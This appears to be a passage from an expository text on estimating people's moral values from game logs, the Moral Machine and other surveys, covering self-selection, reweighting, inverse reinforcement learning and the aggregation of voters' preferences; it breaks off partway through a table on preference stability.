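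All of Riot's employees play the game, and the company wondered whether those who were toxic in matches also caused trouble at work. Riot examined the previous 12 months of every employee's play, according to a case study from Google's human resources project re:Work, quoted in Super Punch (2016). It reported a correlation between toxicity in matches and trouble at work, and found that 25% of the employees it had let go in the past year were unusually toxic players. Passive aggression, such as snarky comments, was among the most common problems.

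To interpret the 25%, we need to know what share of the remaining employees were equally toxic. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees lets 40 go, ten of them toxic players. If 5% of the other 960 are toxic too, then 17% of all toxic players lost their jobs, compared with 3% of everyone else. If 20% of the others are toxic, the figures are 5% and 4%, so toxic players were only slightly more likely to lose their jobs. "Unusually high" suggests that the share among the remaining employees was lower than 25%, but the published accounts do not give it. Even in the first case, 83% of the toxic players kept their jobs, and three-quarters of the employees let go had not been toxic.

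A real correlation could also have several causes. Some people may be hostile everywhere. Others may be unhappy at work, or expect to be fired, and take it out on their teammates in games. Managers at a game company may also play with their staff, or hear how they behave online, and judge them partly on that. Behavior in games would then predict dismissal without predicting behavior in the office.

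Riot then identified its 30 most toxic employees, all junior and new to working life, and sorted them into those who needed a stern warning and those who should leave. Learn Code the Hard Way's *Riot Games is Violating California Employment Law* (2016), which quotes this part of the case study, objects that Riot was judging people by a flawed analysis of how snarky they were. Once an employer dismisses people because of their chat logs, toxicity in chat will predict dismissal even if it doesn't predict conduct at work. Any later analysis would need a separate measure of that conduct, such as complaints from colleagues who have never seen the logs.

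Toxicity also fluctuates like a mood, according to the case study. If so, one bad evening reveals little about a player, and a year of matches is a much better basis for prediction. Riot's analysis supports the modest claim that in one company, where everyone played the same game, some people who were hostile to teammates also lost their jobs. It does not show how well chat logs would predict the conduct of the millions of players who work elsewhere.

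### Why story choices may predict less

Alex's decision about the surrendering prisoner differs from a dictator game or a team chat in several ways that probably make it a weaker predictor. The difference with the best evidence is how closely the choice resembles conduct outside the game. A player who insults a teammate for a mistake is acting much like someone who sends a nasty message to a colleague. Few players will ever hold a gun on a man who has surrendered, so it is unclear what sparing him should predict. It might predict forgiveness toward someone who has wronged the player, but Navarro-Martinez and Pirla warn about such loose analogies.

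Repetition matters too. A regular *League of Legends* player may chat through hundreds of matches a year, while Alex meets this prisoner once per playthrough.

It is less certain how much better games predict conduct outside them when players' choices affect real people. Players in multiplayer games cannot tell themselves that nobody gets hurt, although they may dismiss an insult as banter. But the participants in London also divided real money with real people, and their choices did not predict whether they would help a stranger. The Wall Street Game naming experiments also showed that choices can reveal little about players' concern for others, even when those others lose real money.

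A single-player game could have some of these advantages. Its designers could replace one dramatic decision with dozens of small, everyday ones, such as whether to tell a shopkeeper that he has handed over too much change, and use a currency that takes real effort to earn. Researchers could then see whether the same players are honest about a real mistake. Dai and colleagues used such a test when they repeated their die experiment with 105 students. They deliberately overpaid the students at the end and checked who pointed out the error. Honesty in the two situations was again correlated.

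## Who answers online dilemmas and who plays

A game's records would cover only the people who chose to play it, even if the game predicted those players' conduct perfectly. Researchers call the resulting bias self-selection. The publisher of a game or the owner of a website sees only who turned up, while psychologists who run a laboratory experiment also know whom they invited and who stayed away. The Moral Machine, a website that poses dilemmas about self-driving cars, is useful for studying this bias because its creators have published how people found the site, what it showed them and who some of them were.

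### How the Moral Machine worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the site as a "serious game". The site collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

*Inside the Moral Machine*, by two of the site's builders, describes how these visitors found it. The site opened on June 23, 2016, as a companion to a scientific paper, and crashed within 30 minutes. The team had modeled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. That October it reached the front page of Reddit twice. Later waves of visitors came from news coverage, Japanese Twitter, the Russian-language network VK, and YouTubers who filmed themselves answering the dilemmas. Some visitors had therefore watched a YouTuber play before making their own choices, and may have copied the answers they saw.

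Each screen showed two possible outcomes for a car whose brakes had failed. It could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on an outcome. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain that they left out the option of slowing down and stopping so that nobody could avoid the hard decision. After 13 dilemmas, the site showed visitors which characters they had saved and killed most often and how they compared with everyone else. They could share this summary, fill in an optional survey or start another session.

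A single answer is as ambiguous as Alex's decision about the prisoner. In one dilemma, a car will kill a female doctor crossing against the signal unless it swerves and kills a male doctor crossing legally. A visitor who lets the car hit the woman may value men more, want to punish jaywalkers or think cars should never swerve.

The software separates these explanations by varying the details at random. Each session has two dilemmas about each of six traits (species, age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of victims) and one completely random dilemma. In every dilemma, the software also randomizes which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. So in other gender dilemmas, the man is the one jaywalking, or the woman dies only if the car swerves. Over thousands of answers, the law and the car's course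 favor men and women equally often. If visitors still spare women more often, the victims' gender must be the reason.

Awad and colleagues measure the effect of a trait as how often people spared characters with it minus how often they spared characters without it. The difference is 0.49 for young people compared with old people. Since one of the two groups always dies, visitors must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or 53% against 47%.

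These numbers also depend on which dilemmas the site used. In the main results, the gender dilemmas always have men on one side and women on the other. Awad and colleagues estimate that if half of the dilemmas had set similar groups against each other, such as men against men, the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species would have been half as large, with no change in anyone's values.

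The method also shows much more about large groups than about individuals. A visitor who completes one session answers only two dilemmas that focus on age, and someone choosing by coin toss would spare the younger group both times in one session out of four. Randomization doesn't show why visitors favored the young, either. A visitor may think that a child has more life to lose, or may not want the summary to show that she killed a baby.

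### What 40 million decisions showed

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and, to a lesser degree, women, fit people and pedestrians. They spared executives more often than homeless people.

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similar their visitors' preferences were. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and visitors from this cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America and places with French influence, and its visitors had unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

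The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If everyone completed one session, a difference of 0.49 would have a margin of error of about 0.12 in the smallest sample and 0.002 in the largest. This margin accounts only for chance, so even a very large sample with a small margin could be unrepresentative of its country.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is self-selected, but they find it reassuring that the answers fit what is known about different cultures. *The Moral Machine experiment* reports that the more a country resembles the United States culturally, the more similar its visitors' choices are to those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). Random clicking would not produce this pattern, but it could appear if the site attracted the same unusual kind of person everywhere. Young, educated men in Japan and Brazil may differ from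 each other in the same ways as their countries do, while still differing from older women in their own countries.

The site may also have attracted different kinds of people in different countries. Visitors from poorer countries were more tolerant of jaywalkers, which Awad and colleagues suggest is because these visitors see rules broken more often. But where few people have internet access, visitors probably come from a wealthier minority. Comparing them with a broader group of visitors from a rich country could exaggerate or hide the difference between the two countries.

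### Who the visitors were

Four months after the launch, the team added an optional survey about visitors' age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. About a fifth of all visitors, 492,921 people, filled it in. Around 70% of them were men and 28% were women. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The American respondents were also younger and more often male than the people in US census data. People who took the survey made similar choices to those who didn't, so the survey probably gives a fair picture of the site's visitors.

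Unequal group sizes are fairly easy to correct by reweighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose 70 of 100 visitors are men, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women choose option A. Then 42 men and 12 women choose A, so the raw share is 54%. To give each sex half the weight, a researcher counts each man as 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 of a person, and each woman as 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The 42 men then count as 30 people and the 12 women as 20, so the balanced share is 50%.

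This correction works only if the women who visited would answer like the women who didn't. Suppose they wouldn't, perhaps because most of the women came from a gaming channel whose fans have unusual views:

| Group | Share of visitors | Visitors who choose A | Everyone in the group who would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Women | 30% | 40% | 70% |

In the whole population, 65% would choose A. The raw figure of 54% was too low, and reweighting lowers it further, to 50%, because it gives more weight to the women who visited, who are unlike most women. A researcher with only the visitors' answers could not detect the error, and another million visitors from the same channel would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

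Awad and colleagues reweighted their American data by age, gender, income and education together. They divided people into 300 groups, such as young women with a certain income and level of education, and weighted each group to match its share of the census data. Twenty of the groups, which covered less than 4% of the census data, had no respondents. The reweighting made little difference to any preference except the one for sparing pedestrians.

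Reweighting had little effect because the men and women who visited mostly agreed with each other. No characteristic in the survey changed how often people chose the more popular option by more than ten percentage points, so reducing the share of men from 70% to 50% could change the overall result by two points at most. Agreement among visitors doesn't show that people who stayed away would agree with them, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a strong assumption about those people.

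They also suggest that their visitors may represent the people who matter most for this question, namely technology enthusiasts likely to be the first to use self-driving cars. This makes sense for predicting who will buy such a car, but the cars will also drive past people who never chose to be involved with them, and those people's values matter too.

Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each country. If all countries count equally, Luxembourg has as much influence as India. If countries are weighted by population, a few large ones dominate. If researchers use the answers as they came in, the result depends on where the site went viral. Awad and colleagues consider each choice defensible and open to criticism. No statistical test can settle which to use, because the disagreement is about whose values should count.

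Researchers still use this data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the answers to model each country as a voter, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures language models against the global averages. Any bias in who visited the site carries over to both papers.

### Asking people who did not seek out the dilemmas

A better way to check for self-selection is to ask similar questions of people who didn't seek them out, as Bigman and Gray (2020) did in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited British and American samples through a survey company, matching each country's population in gender and ethnicity and roughly in age, and analyzed the answers of 2,352 people who passed attention checks. About half had to choose which group a car should kill, as on the Moral Machine, and their answers closely matched its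 global results. People who join survey panels are also volunteers, but they probably didn't join because they enjoy dilemmas about cars. Self-selection therefore does not seem to explain the main preferences, at least in these two countries.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* is less reassuring, despite its 70,000 participants, because they answered classic trolley problems on the Moral Machine website itself and so arrived in much the same way. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* offers a stronger comparison, with seven studies in the United States and Denmark designed to replicate the Moral Machine. According to a later summary by Habla and colleagues, participants in these studies, like the site's visitors, favored children and were more willing to sacrifice pedestrians who broke the rules.

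Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) used a representative Swedish sample for *Should it stay, or swerve?* They invited 2,500 members of a university survey panel in 2017, and 1,317 answered at least one dilemma. In each, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill the pedestrians on a crossing. When everyone involved was an adult and nobody had broken a rule, 78% of choices sacrificed the passengers. That share rose to 89% when the pedestrians were children and fell to 61% when they were jaywalking.

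The 78% looks very different from the Moral Machine's weak preference for sparing pedestrians, but self-selection may not be the reason. In the Swedish survey, the car killed pedestrians only if it swerved, so people who think a car should stay on course would also spare the pedestrians. The Moral Machine varied whether the car swerved and whom it killed separately. The effects of age and jaywalking are easier to compare, and they have the same direction in both studies.

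Habla and colleagues also followed each person across ten dilemmas. In the version without children or jaywalkers, 67% of choices saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, but only 24% of people did so every time. More than half sacrificed the passengers in all ten dilemmas, whatever the group sizes. Many people were probably following a simpler rule that often happened to save more people, so the 67% total doesn't show that two-thirds of Swedes are utilitarians.

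### When people can refuse to choose

Bigman and Gray made half of their participants choose which group to save and gave the other half a third option, treating both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Most people also chose equal treatment when the groups differed in age, fitness or social status. In another experiment, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored such personal features to one that considered them. A forced choice can therefore show which group people favor without showing that they would rather treat both equally.

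Awad and colleagues object to the wording in a reply published with the criticism. The options to save one group mentioned killing the other, while "treat equally" didn't mention death. They point out that describing equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would be just as accurate. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second experiment, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

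The reply also argues that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored a trait by deciding on other grounds. For example, someone who thought age was irrelevant could have chosen based on who was crossing legally. If millions of people had done this, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page where visitors could adjust a slider for each trait, with the middle position meaning that the trait should not matter. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common answer for gender and fitness, but not for age or obeying the law. The gap was clearest for social status, where visitors had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider. Their choices about status seem to have revealed a bias that they would not endorse on reflection.

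The sliders were not a neutral test, however, because each one started near the position the site had estimated from the visitor's own choices. People may have left them there out of laziness or a wish to look consistent. Awad and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the results were similar when they counted only the sliders that people had moved. But people who moved a slider may still have stopped too close to where it started.

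In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced the vague third option of equal treatment with rules a car could follow: staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose these impartial rules 90% of the time when the victims differed in gender and 74% when they differed in status, but only 41% when one was a child and the other elderly. Staying on course was the most popular rule. The percentages are rough because the study had only 102 participants from an online panel, but the large gap between gender and age fits the slider data. Many people seem to keep their preference for children even when they can choose equal treatment, whereas the preference for women mostly disappears.

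Games often force choices in the same way. A player who must side with one of two factions may think both are equally bad. If the designers let her walk away, researchers may be able to see this in the log, as long as it records walking away as a choice rather than as missing data.

### How a game filters its players

Playing a game has more requirements than visiting a free website. A person has to own the right device, pay for the game, meet the age limit and want to play that kind of story. *Detroit: Become Human* came out on PlayStation 4 more than a year before it reached PCs, so its early worldwide statistics covered only people who played on that console. Someone who pays full price in the first week is probably keener on the genre than someone who gets the game years later in a sale or through a subscription. A game's totals can therefore change over time because different people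 are playing, even if nobody's values have changed.

Age limits exclude some teenagers, but others play anyway, often on a parent's account. The account may then list a 45-year-old father when the player was his 14-year-old daughter. To reweight a game's records by age and gender, researchers need to know who was playing, and telemetry usually doesn't show this.

A general survey of people who play games would include many who only play puzzles on their phones, so its averages would be a poor guide to who plays a violent role-playing game. Surveys of players who enjoy moral choices have their own bias. Lange's respondents, for example, had chosen both to play games with these choices and to answer questions about them.

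Comparing countries is also difficult because players may not all have the same options. In the Japanese version of *Fallout 3*, for example, the publisher removed the option to blow up a town with an atomic bomb. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude from the records that Japanese players are more merciful than players elsewhere.

The most serious problem arises when the value researchers want to measure also affects who chooses to play. Suppose half of all adults are gentle and would spare a surrendering prisoner 90% of the time, while the other half would do so 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. If 5% of the gentle half and 20% of the others buy a violent shooter, only one player in five is gentle, and the game's records would show prisoners being spared 58% of the time. Reweighting by age and gender will not help if both halves have the same mix of ages and genders. The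 bias could also go the other way, since a game advertised for its difficult moral choices may attract people who take morality unusually seriously.

The filtering continues after people start to play. The makers of *inFamous* killed off their hero because of trophy data that counted only players who reached an ending. The data left out anyone who gave up halfway, perhaps because they hated what the story made them do.

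### How heavy players fill a log

People who play a game more often account for more of the choices in its log. Suppose 90 people play once and spare the prisoner 80% of the time, while ten enthusiasts play ten times each and spare him 20% of the time. The log then contains 190 choices, of which 72 + 20 = 92, or 48%, are merciful. If each person counts equally, the average is 74%. The merciful share of the log falls below half because the enthusiasts, a tenth of the players, made more than half of the choices.

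The Moral Machine had the same problem, because people could complete as many sessions as they liked. Some may also have changed their answers after seeing their summary. Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only each person's first completed session, and the preferences were similar in direction and size. Results from first playthroughs are less likely to match results from all playthroughs in story games, which people often replay to see what they missed.

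Counting only completed first playthroughs would create another bias by leaving out everyone who gave up. It would be better to count each player's first decision in every scene they reached, whether or not they finished the game. Researchers could then compare players who finished with those who quit, at least in the early scenes that both groups played.

Researchers could test how much self-selection matters in a particular game by doing what Bigman and Gray did for the Moral Machine. They could give a representative sample of adults the game and a suitable device, pay them to play, and compare their choices with those of ordinary customers. But many of the recruits would be new to games, so the fairest comparison would be with customers who are also playing their first game of this kind.

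## How values are estimated from recorded choices

Even with records from a representative group of players, researchers need a way to estimate what people value from their choices. The formula in the first section does this for a single choice between two options, but in a real game a player makes hundreds of small moves, many of which matter only because of what they lead to. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main family of methods for estimating values from records of such moves.

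### From behavior to a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The programmer writes a reward function, a formula that gives each outcome a number, and the program learns to act in ways that make the total as large as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with a record of behavior and look for the reward function that would best explain it. "Reward" here covers anything a player might want, including another person's welfare, and not just the points a game awards.

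Players make mistakes, so researchers don't expect them to take the best course of action every time. The standard rule makes a course of action likelier the higher its total reward:

P(course) = exp(total reward of that course) / sum of exp(total reward) over all available courses

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call someone who follows this rule "noisily rational". With only two courses, the log-odds of choosing one equal its total minus the other's, as in the earlier formula.

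Suppose Dana has a minute to cook in a game. She can put every onion in her own pot or make a detour to give one to a neighbor who is falling behind. Her reward function has two features, with a weight of *a* for each onion in her own pot and *b* for each onion her neighbor gets. She plays many rounds in two kitchens, and helping takes longer in one than in the other:

| Kitchen | Total if she keeps cooking | Total if she helps | Difference | How often she helps |
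|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor far away | 6*a* | 4*a* + *b* | *b* − 2*a* | 18% |
| Neighbor close by | 6*a* | 5*a* + *b* | *b* − *a* | 38% |

Dana's helping rates of 18% and 38% correspond to log-odds of about −1.5 and −0.5. So *b* − 2*a* = −1.5 and *b* − *a* = −0.5, which gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. This means Dana gives her neighbor's onion half as much weight as her own.

Her choices in one kitchen would not have been enough to determine her weights. Weights of *a* = 2 and *b* = 2.5 also predict that she helps a distant neighbor 18% of the time, but someone with those weights cares more about her neighbor's onions than her own and would help a nearby neighbor 62% of the time.

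### Learning generosity from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could learn from records of a group's play how generous the group is. An earlier version, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), compares this to how a child learns the values of the culture she grows up in.

The researchers recruited 300 American adults online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latino culture as more focused on the group. Everyone played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game about running a kitchen. In each 60-second round, two chefs cooked onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen and earned 10 points for every soup they delivered. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much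 farther. Participants could leave an onion for the other chef on a "cooperation bridge", but this took time away from their own cooking. The other chef, which participants didn't know was a computer program, called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

Oliveira and colleagues measured altruism as the number of onions a player shared per soup she delivered. In the first round, Latino participants averaged 0.24 and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the two groups overlapped heavily. By these figures, group membership explained only about 4% of the variation in sharing. The measure also mixes generosity with speed. A slow cook who shares one onion and delivers one soup scores 1, while a fast cook who shares two onions and delivers four soups scores 0.5.

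Gender may explain part of the gap. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues report in their appendix that men shared about 10% more than women. If that 10% means 0.1 more onions per soup, the Latino group's larger share of men would account for about a quarter of the gap. Latino participants still shared significantly more when the researchers controlled for gender, but the AI agents learned from the unadjusted records.

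For the training data, the researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 sequences, or 16%, ended at the bridge. Nobody can list every possible course of action in such a game, so the algorithm improves a guess step by step:

1. It starts with a random reward function, a small neural network that turns 18 numbers describing the scene into a reward. These include the chef's position and whether there is an onion on the bridge.
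2. It trains a simulated chef to collect as much of this reward as possible.
3. It compares how often the simulated chef and the human players end up in each situation.
4. It raises the reward for situations that the humans reach more often than the simulated chef, lowers it for those they reach less often, and goes back to step 2.

Oliveira and colleagues then scaled the results so that having onions in one's own pot had a weight of 1. The other chef having an onion had a weight of 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 for the one trained on White players. These weights don't show that the Latino players cared three times as much about others, because they shared only 1.7 times as many onions per soup and the reward functions also included other features related to helping, such as an onion lying on the bridge.

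The researchers tested whether the agents' generosity carried over to new situations. They first rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two and about the same in one. In every layout, sharing was more rewarding, relative to cooking, for the agent trained on Latino players than for the other agent.

The researchers also tested the agents on a problem about money. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent, while both had to pay unpredictable expenses. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often. But the researchers had manually replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and kept the weights of 0.27 and 0.08. An agent that gains more from another agent's solvency will donate more. The test therefore shows that the learned weights can guide behavior in a new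 task, but not that Latino and White people would differ in the same way when donating money. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this with human participants. If people behaved differently from the agents, they write, the AI would be "culturally misaligned".

Rajesh Rao, who worked on the experiment, told the University of Washington (2025) that a company could use this approach to fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. Group membership explained so little of the sharing that a model tuned to a group's average would be wrong about many of its members.

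### What sharing an onion measures

Participants who helped the other chef gave up a few seconds and perhaps some points, which were worth nothing outside the game. They received about $2 however they played. Their choices may show whether they notice someone at a disadvantage and help when it is easy, but not whether they would help if it meant losing a day's pay. In the donation experiments in Spain, people's generosity with money from the researchers did little to predict their generosity with money they had earned. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the groups might change if players earned money for each soup.

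The learned weight also depends on how much players want to score. Suppose two groups both give another player's onion a weight of 0.2, but one gives its own onions a weight of 1 and the other only 0.7. Scaling each group's weight on its own onions to 1 makes the weights on the other player's onion 0.20 and 0.29. The second group looks more altruistic, but it only cares less about scoring. As with the bounties discussed earlier, researchers would need to vary the game's rewards to separate the two explanations.

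Players' generosity also changed within minutes. In the second round, participants switched to the side with the long walk, and the program gave onions to half of them, chosen at random. In the third round, back on the easier side, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first round. The others shared about as much as before. Fitting a reward function to the third round would have made many of the same people look more altruistic. Their values may have changed, or they may have valued returning favors all along. The reward function couldn't distinguish between these explanations because none of its 18 inputs recorded whether anyone had helped the player before.

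### When opposite values fit the same log

The calculation for Dana assumed that she was trying, with some random error, to get what she wanted. A kind person playing a villain isn't doing that. Armstrong and Mindermann separate a person's reward function from her "planner", which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including habits, biases and mistakes. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof is short because a planner can produce the observed behavior whatever the reward function is.

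For example, three players who shoot every prisoner in a game could have entirely different values:

| Player | Value she places on the prisoner's life | How she turns her values into choices |
|---|---|---|
| A kind person playing a villain | Positive | Does the opposite of what she values |
| An unkind person playing as herself | Negative | Does what she values |
| An indifferent person following a guide | Zero | Does what the guide says |

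The kind villain and the unkind player would make the same choice in every scene, because reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged. More data can't show which of them a researcher is observing, since the ambiguity remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. A second kitchen was enough to find Dana's weights only because the rule linking her wants to her actions was fixed in advance.

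Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle scientists often use to choose the simplest explanation, doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the kind villain and the unkind player are about equally simple explanations.

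Some absurd explanations of a person's choices are probably simpler than the true one, such as that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and so never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation would have to include many human quirks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that such details make the true explanation complex.

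An AI system that got the sign wrong would do the opposite of what the person wanted. It also could not discover the mistake by checking its predictions against her behavior, because they would all be correct.

### What breaks the tie

People guess each other's values all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior.

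The standard rule of inverse reinforcement learning is one such assumption, since it presumes that people mostly act on what they want. This would usually work for Dana. For a committed role-player who is cruel in the game, it would produce a wrong estimate with high statistical confidence, because her choices are so consistent.

Researchers could ask a player beforehand whether she intends to play as herself, but her answer is also behavior they have to interpret. It helps them choose between the explanations only if they assume that she understands the question and answers honestly. They could also compare her game choices with choices that have real consequences. If she shoots every virtual prisoner but gives up money to spare real people pain, it becomes much more likely that she was playing a villain. This assumes that she acts on her values when someone could really get hurt, and that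 she brings the same values to the game. Both assumptions are plausible, but researchers can't get them from the game log.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show that the same choice can fit opposite goals. A player has a very strong hand, and her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence means he has the tens. If she were a computer program, researchers could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. With a human player, they could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but they would still have to assume that she wants roughly the same thing in both hands.

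Observing players with different partners can help too. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each player's total reward has two parts:

total reward = own reward + λ × average of the other players' own rewards

λ (lambda) is the player's level of altruism. It is 0 for someone who ignores others, 1 for someone who cares about them as much as herself, and −1 for someone who wants to harm them as much as she wants to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that researchers can separate a player's own reward from her altruism if they observe players in enough groups that are sufficiently different from each other.

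A player who keeps passing onions across the counter in a cooking game may enjoy passing them, or she may want her partner to do well. A researcher could pair her with someone who needs onions and then with someone who has no use for them. If she passes just as many to both, she probably isn't doing it to help them.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on randomly generated games and on a version of *Overcooked* with antisocial chefs. When a method failed to separate the two parts, agents meant to be altruistic could work against the others.

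The model assumes that players know what the others want and are equally altruistic toward everyone. Someone who plays a villain with every partner would therefore get a negative λ, however kind she is outside the game, and changing her partners would not reveal that she was playing a role.

### Combining a million people's weights

Even if researchers could estimate each person's weights correctly, an AI system that makes decisions for many people would need a way to combine them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from 18,254,285 answers that 1,303,778 visitors had given on the Moral Machine. They argue that even ethicists disagree about the right principles, so a machine could rely on a vote instead. Their system has four steps:

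1. **Collect comparisons.** Each voter chooses between pairs of possible accidents.
2. **Model each voter.** Like the value-of-life model for driving simulators, the system assigns numerical values to possible outcomes. It describes each accident by features such as the number, age and gender of the victims, and estimates how much weight a voter gives each feature.
3. **Merge the voters.** It combines everyone's weights into a single model, giving each voter equal importance.
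4. **Decide.** In an emergency, the merged model ranks the options that the car actually has.

Noothigattu and colleagues merge the million separate models in advance because a car with only a split second to react can't run them all. They intend the system only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't determine what to do.

The system has about 14 answers per voter, so its estimates of individual weights are rough. Noothigattu and colleagues also had to choose a voting rule, and different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. They prove that in their model, the option with the highest score is at least tied for first place under many common rules. But this result applies to the preferences generated by the merged model, which may differ from the voters' own. Much of the moral decision therefore happens in the third step, when the system merges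 the preferences of people who disagree.

Suppose that 70 of 100 voters care only about saving the young, with a weight of 1 on age, and the other 30 care only about whether pedestrians are crossing legally, with a weight of 1 on the law. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 for age and 0.3 for the law. If a car using these averages has to hit either a jaywalking child or an adult crossing legally, it always spares the child. The 30 voters never get their way in these cases. Picking one voter at random to decide each case would give them their way 30% of the time, but the car would then treat identical cases differently.

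Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, criticize averaging because a minority can prevail in a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, even when everyone answers honestly. They analyze a population with one majority and one minority, where the members of each group agree with one another.

Averaging voters' weights can also let a minority overrule a majority. If 60 voters have a weight of 0.5 in favor of an option and 40 have a weight of 1 against it, the average is −0.1, and the 40 win. In this kind of model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights, so the 40 may win because they feel more strongly or only because they paid more attention to the questions.

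Noothigattu and colleagues quote a reasonable argument for aggregation from Conitzer and others, which is that individuals make moral mistakes that may cancel out when many people vote. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that this works only for some kinds of questions. In a famous example from 1907, a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, and the average was very close to the truth. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but moral questions have no such measurement. The paper points out that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some areas the majority shares it. Averaging more answers from those areas would estimate the prejudice more precisely without making it right.

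*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar point about another model of Moral Machine answers, which estimates the "utility" people assign to saving, for example, a young person instead of an old one. Utilitarian philosophers use "utility" to mean something that is good in itself, but the model's estimates only measure what people prefer.

### When people change their answers

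All these methods treat a person's answer as evidence of a preference that she will still have tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeating questions across up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants read about two fictional patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Each session had 60 questions, including six that appeared every time, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognize.

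Boerstler and colleagues analyzed the answers of 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, after excluding people who answered fewer than half of the questions. When nearly everyone agreed on a case, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial cases in the larger experiment, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated questions. The researchers also cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about sacrificial dilemmas.

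Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants changed their answers. In the controversial cases, they took longer when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one. They were also less consistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar totals, as the standard rule predicts. Under that rule, a participant whose total is 1.8 points higher for one patient than for the other should choose the higher-scoring patient 86% of the time, even if her values never change.

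This causes a practical problem because close calls are also the most informative questions, as the example of Maya and Leo showed. Suppose a researcher asks someone ten different questions once each, and she has an 86% chance of giving her usual answer to each. The chance that all ten answers match her usual ones is 22%. A model fitted to that one session will probably count some answers she wouldn't usually give as part of her values.

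Boerstler and colleagues measured how much this matters by fitting a separate model to each participant's answers from each session. They then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients:

| Models compared | Agreement, smaller experiment | Agreement, larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
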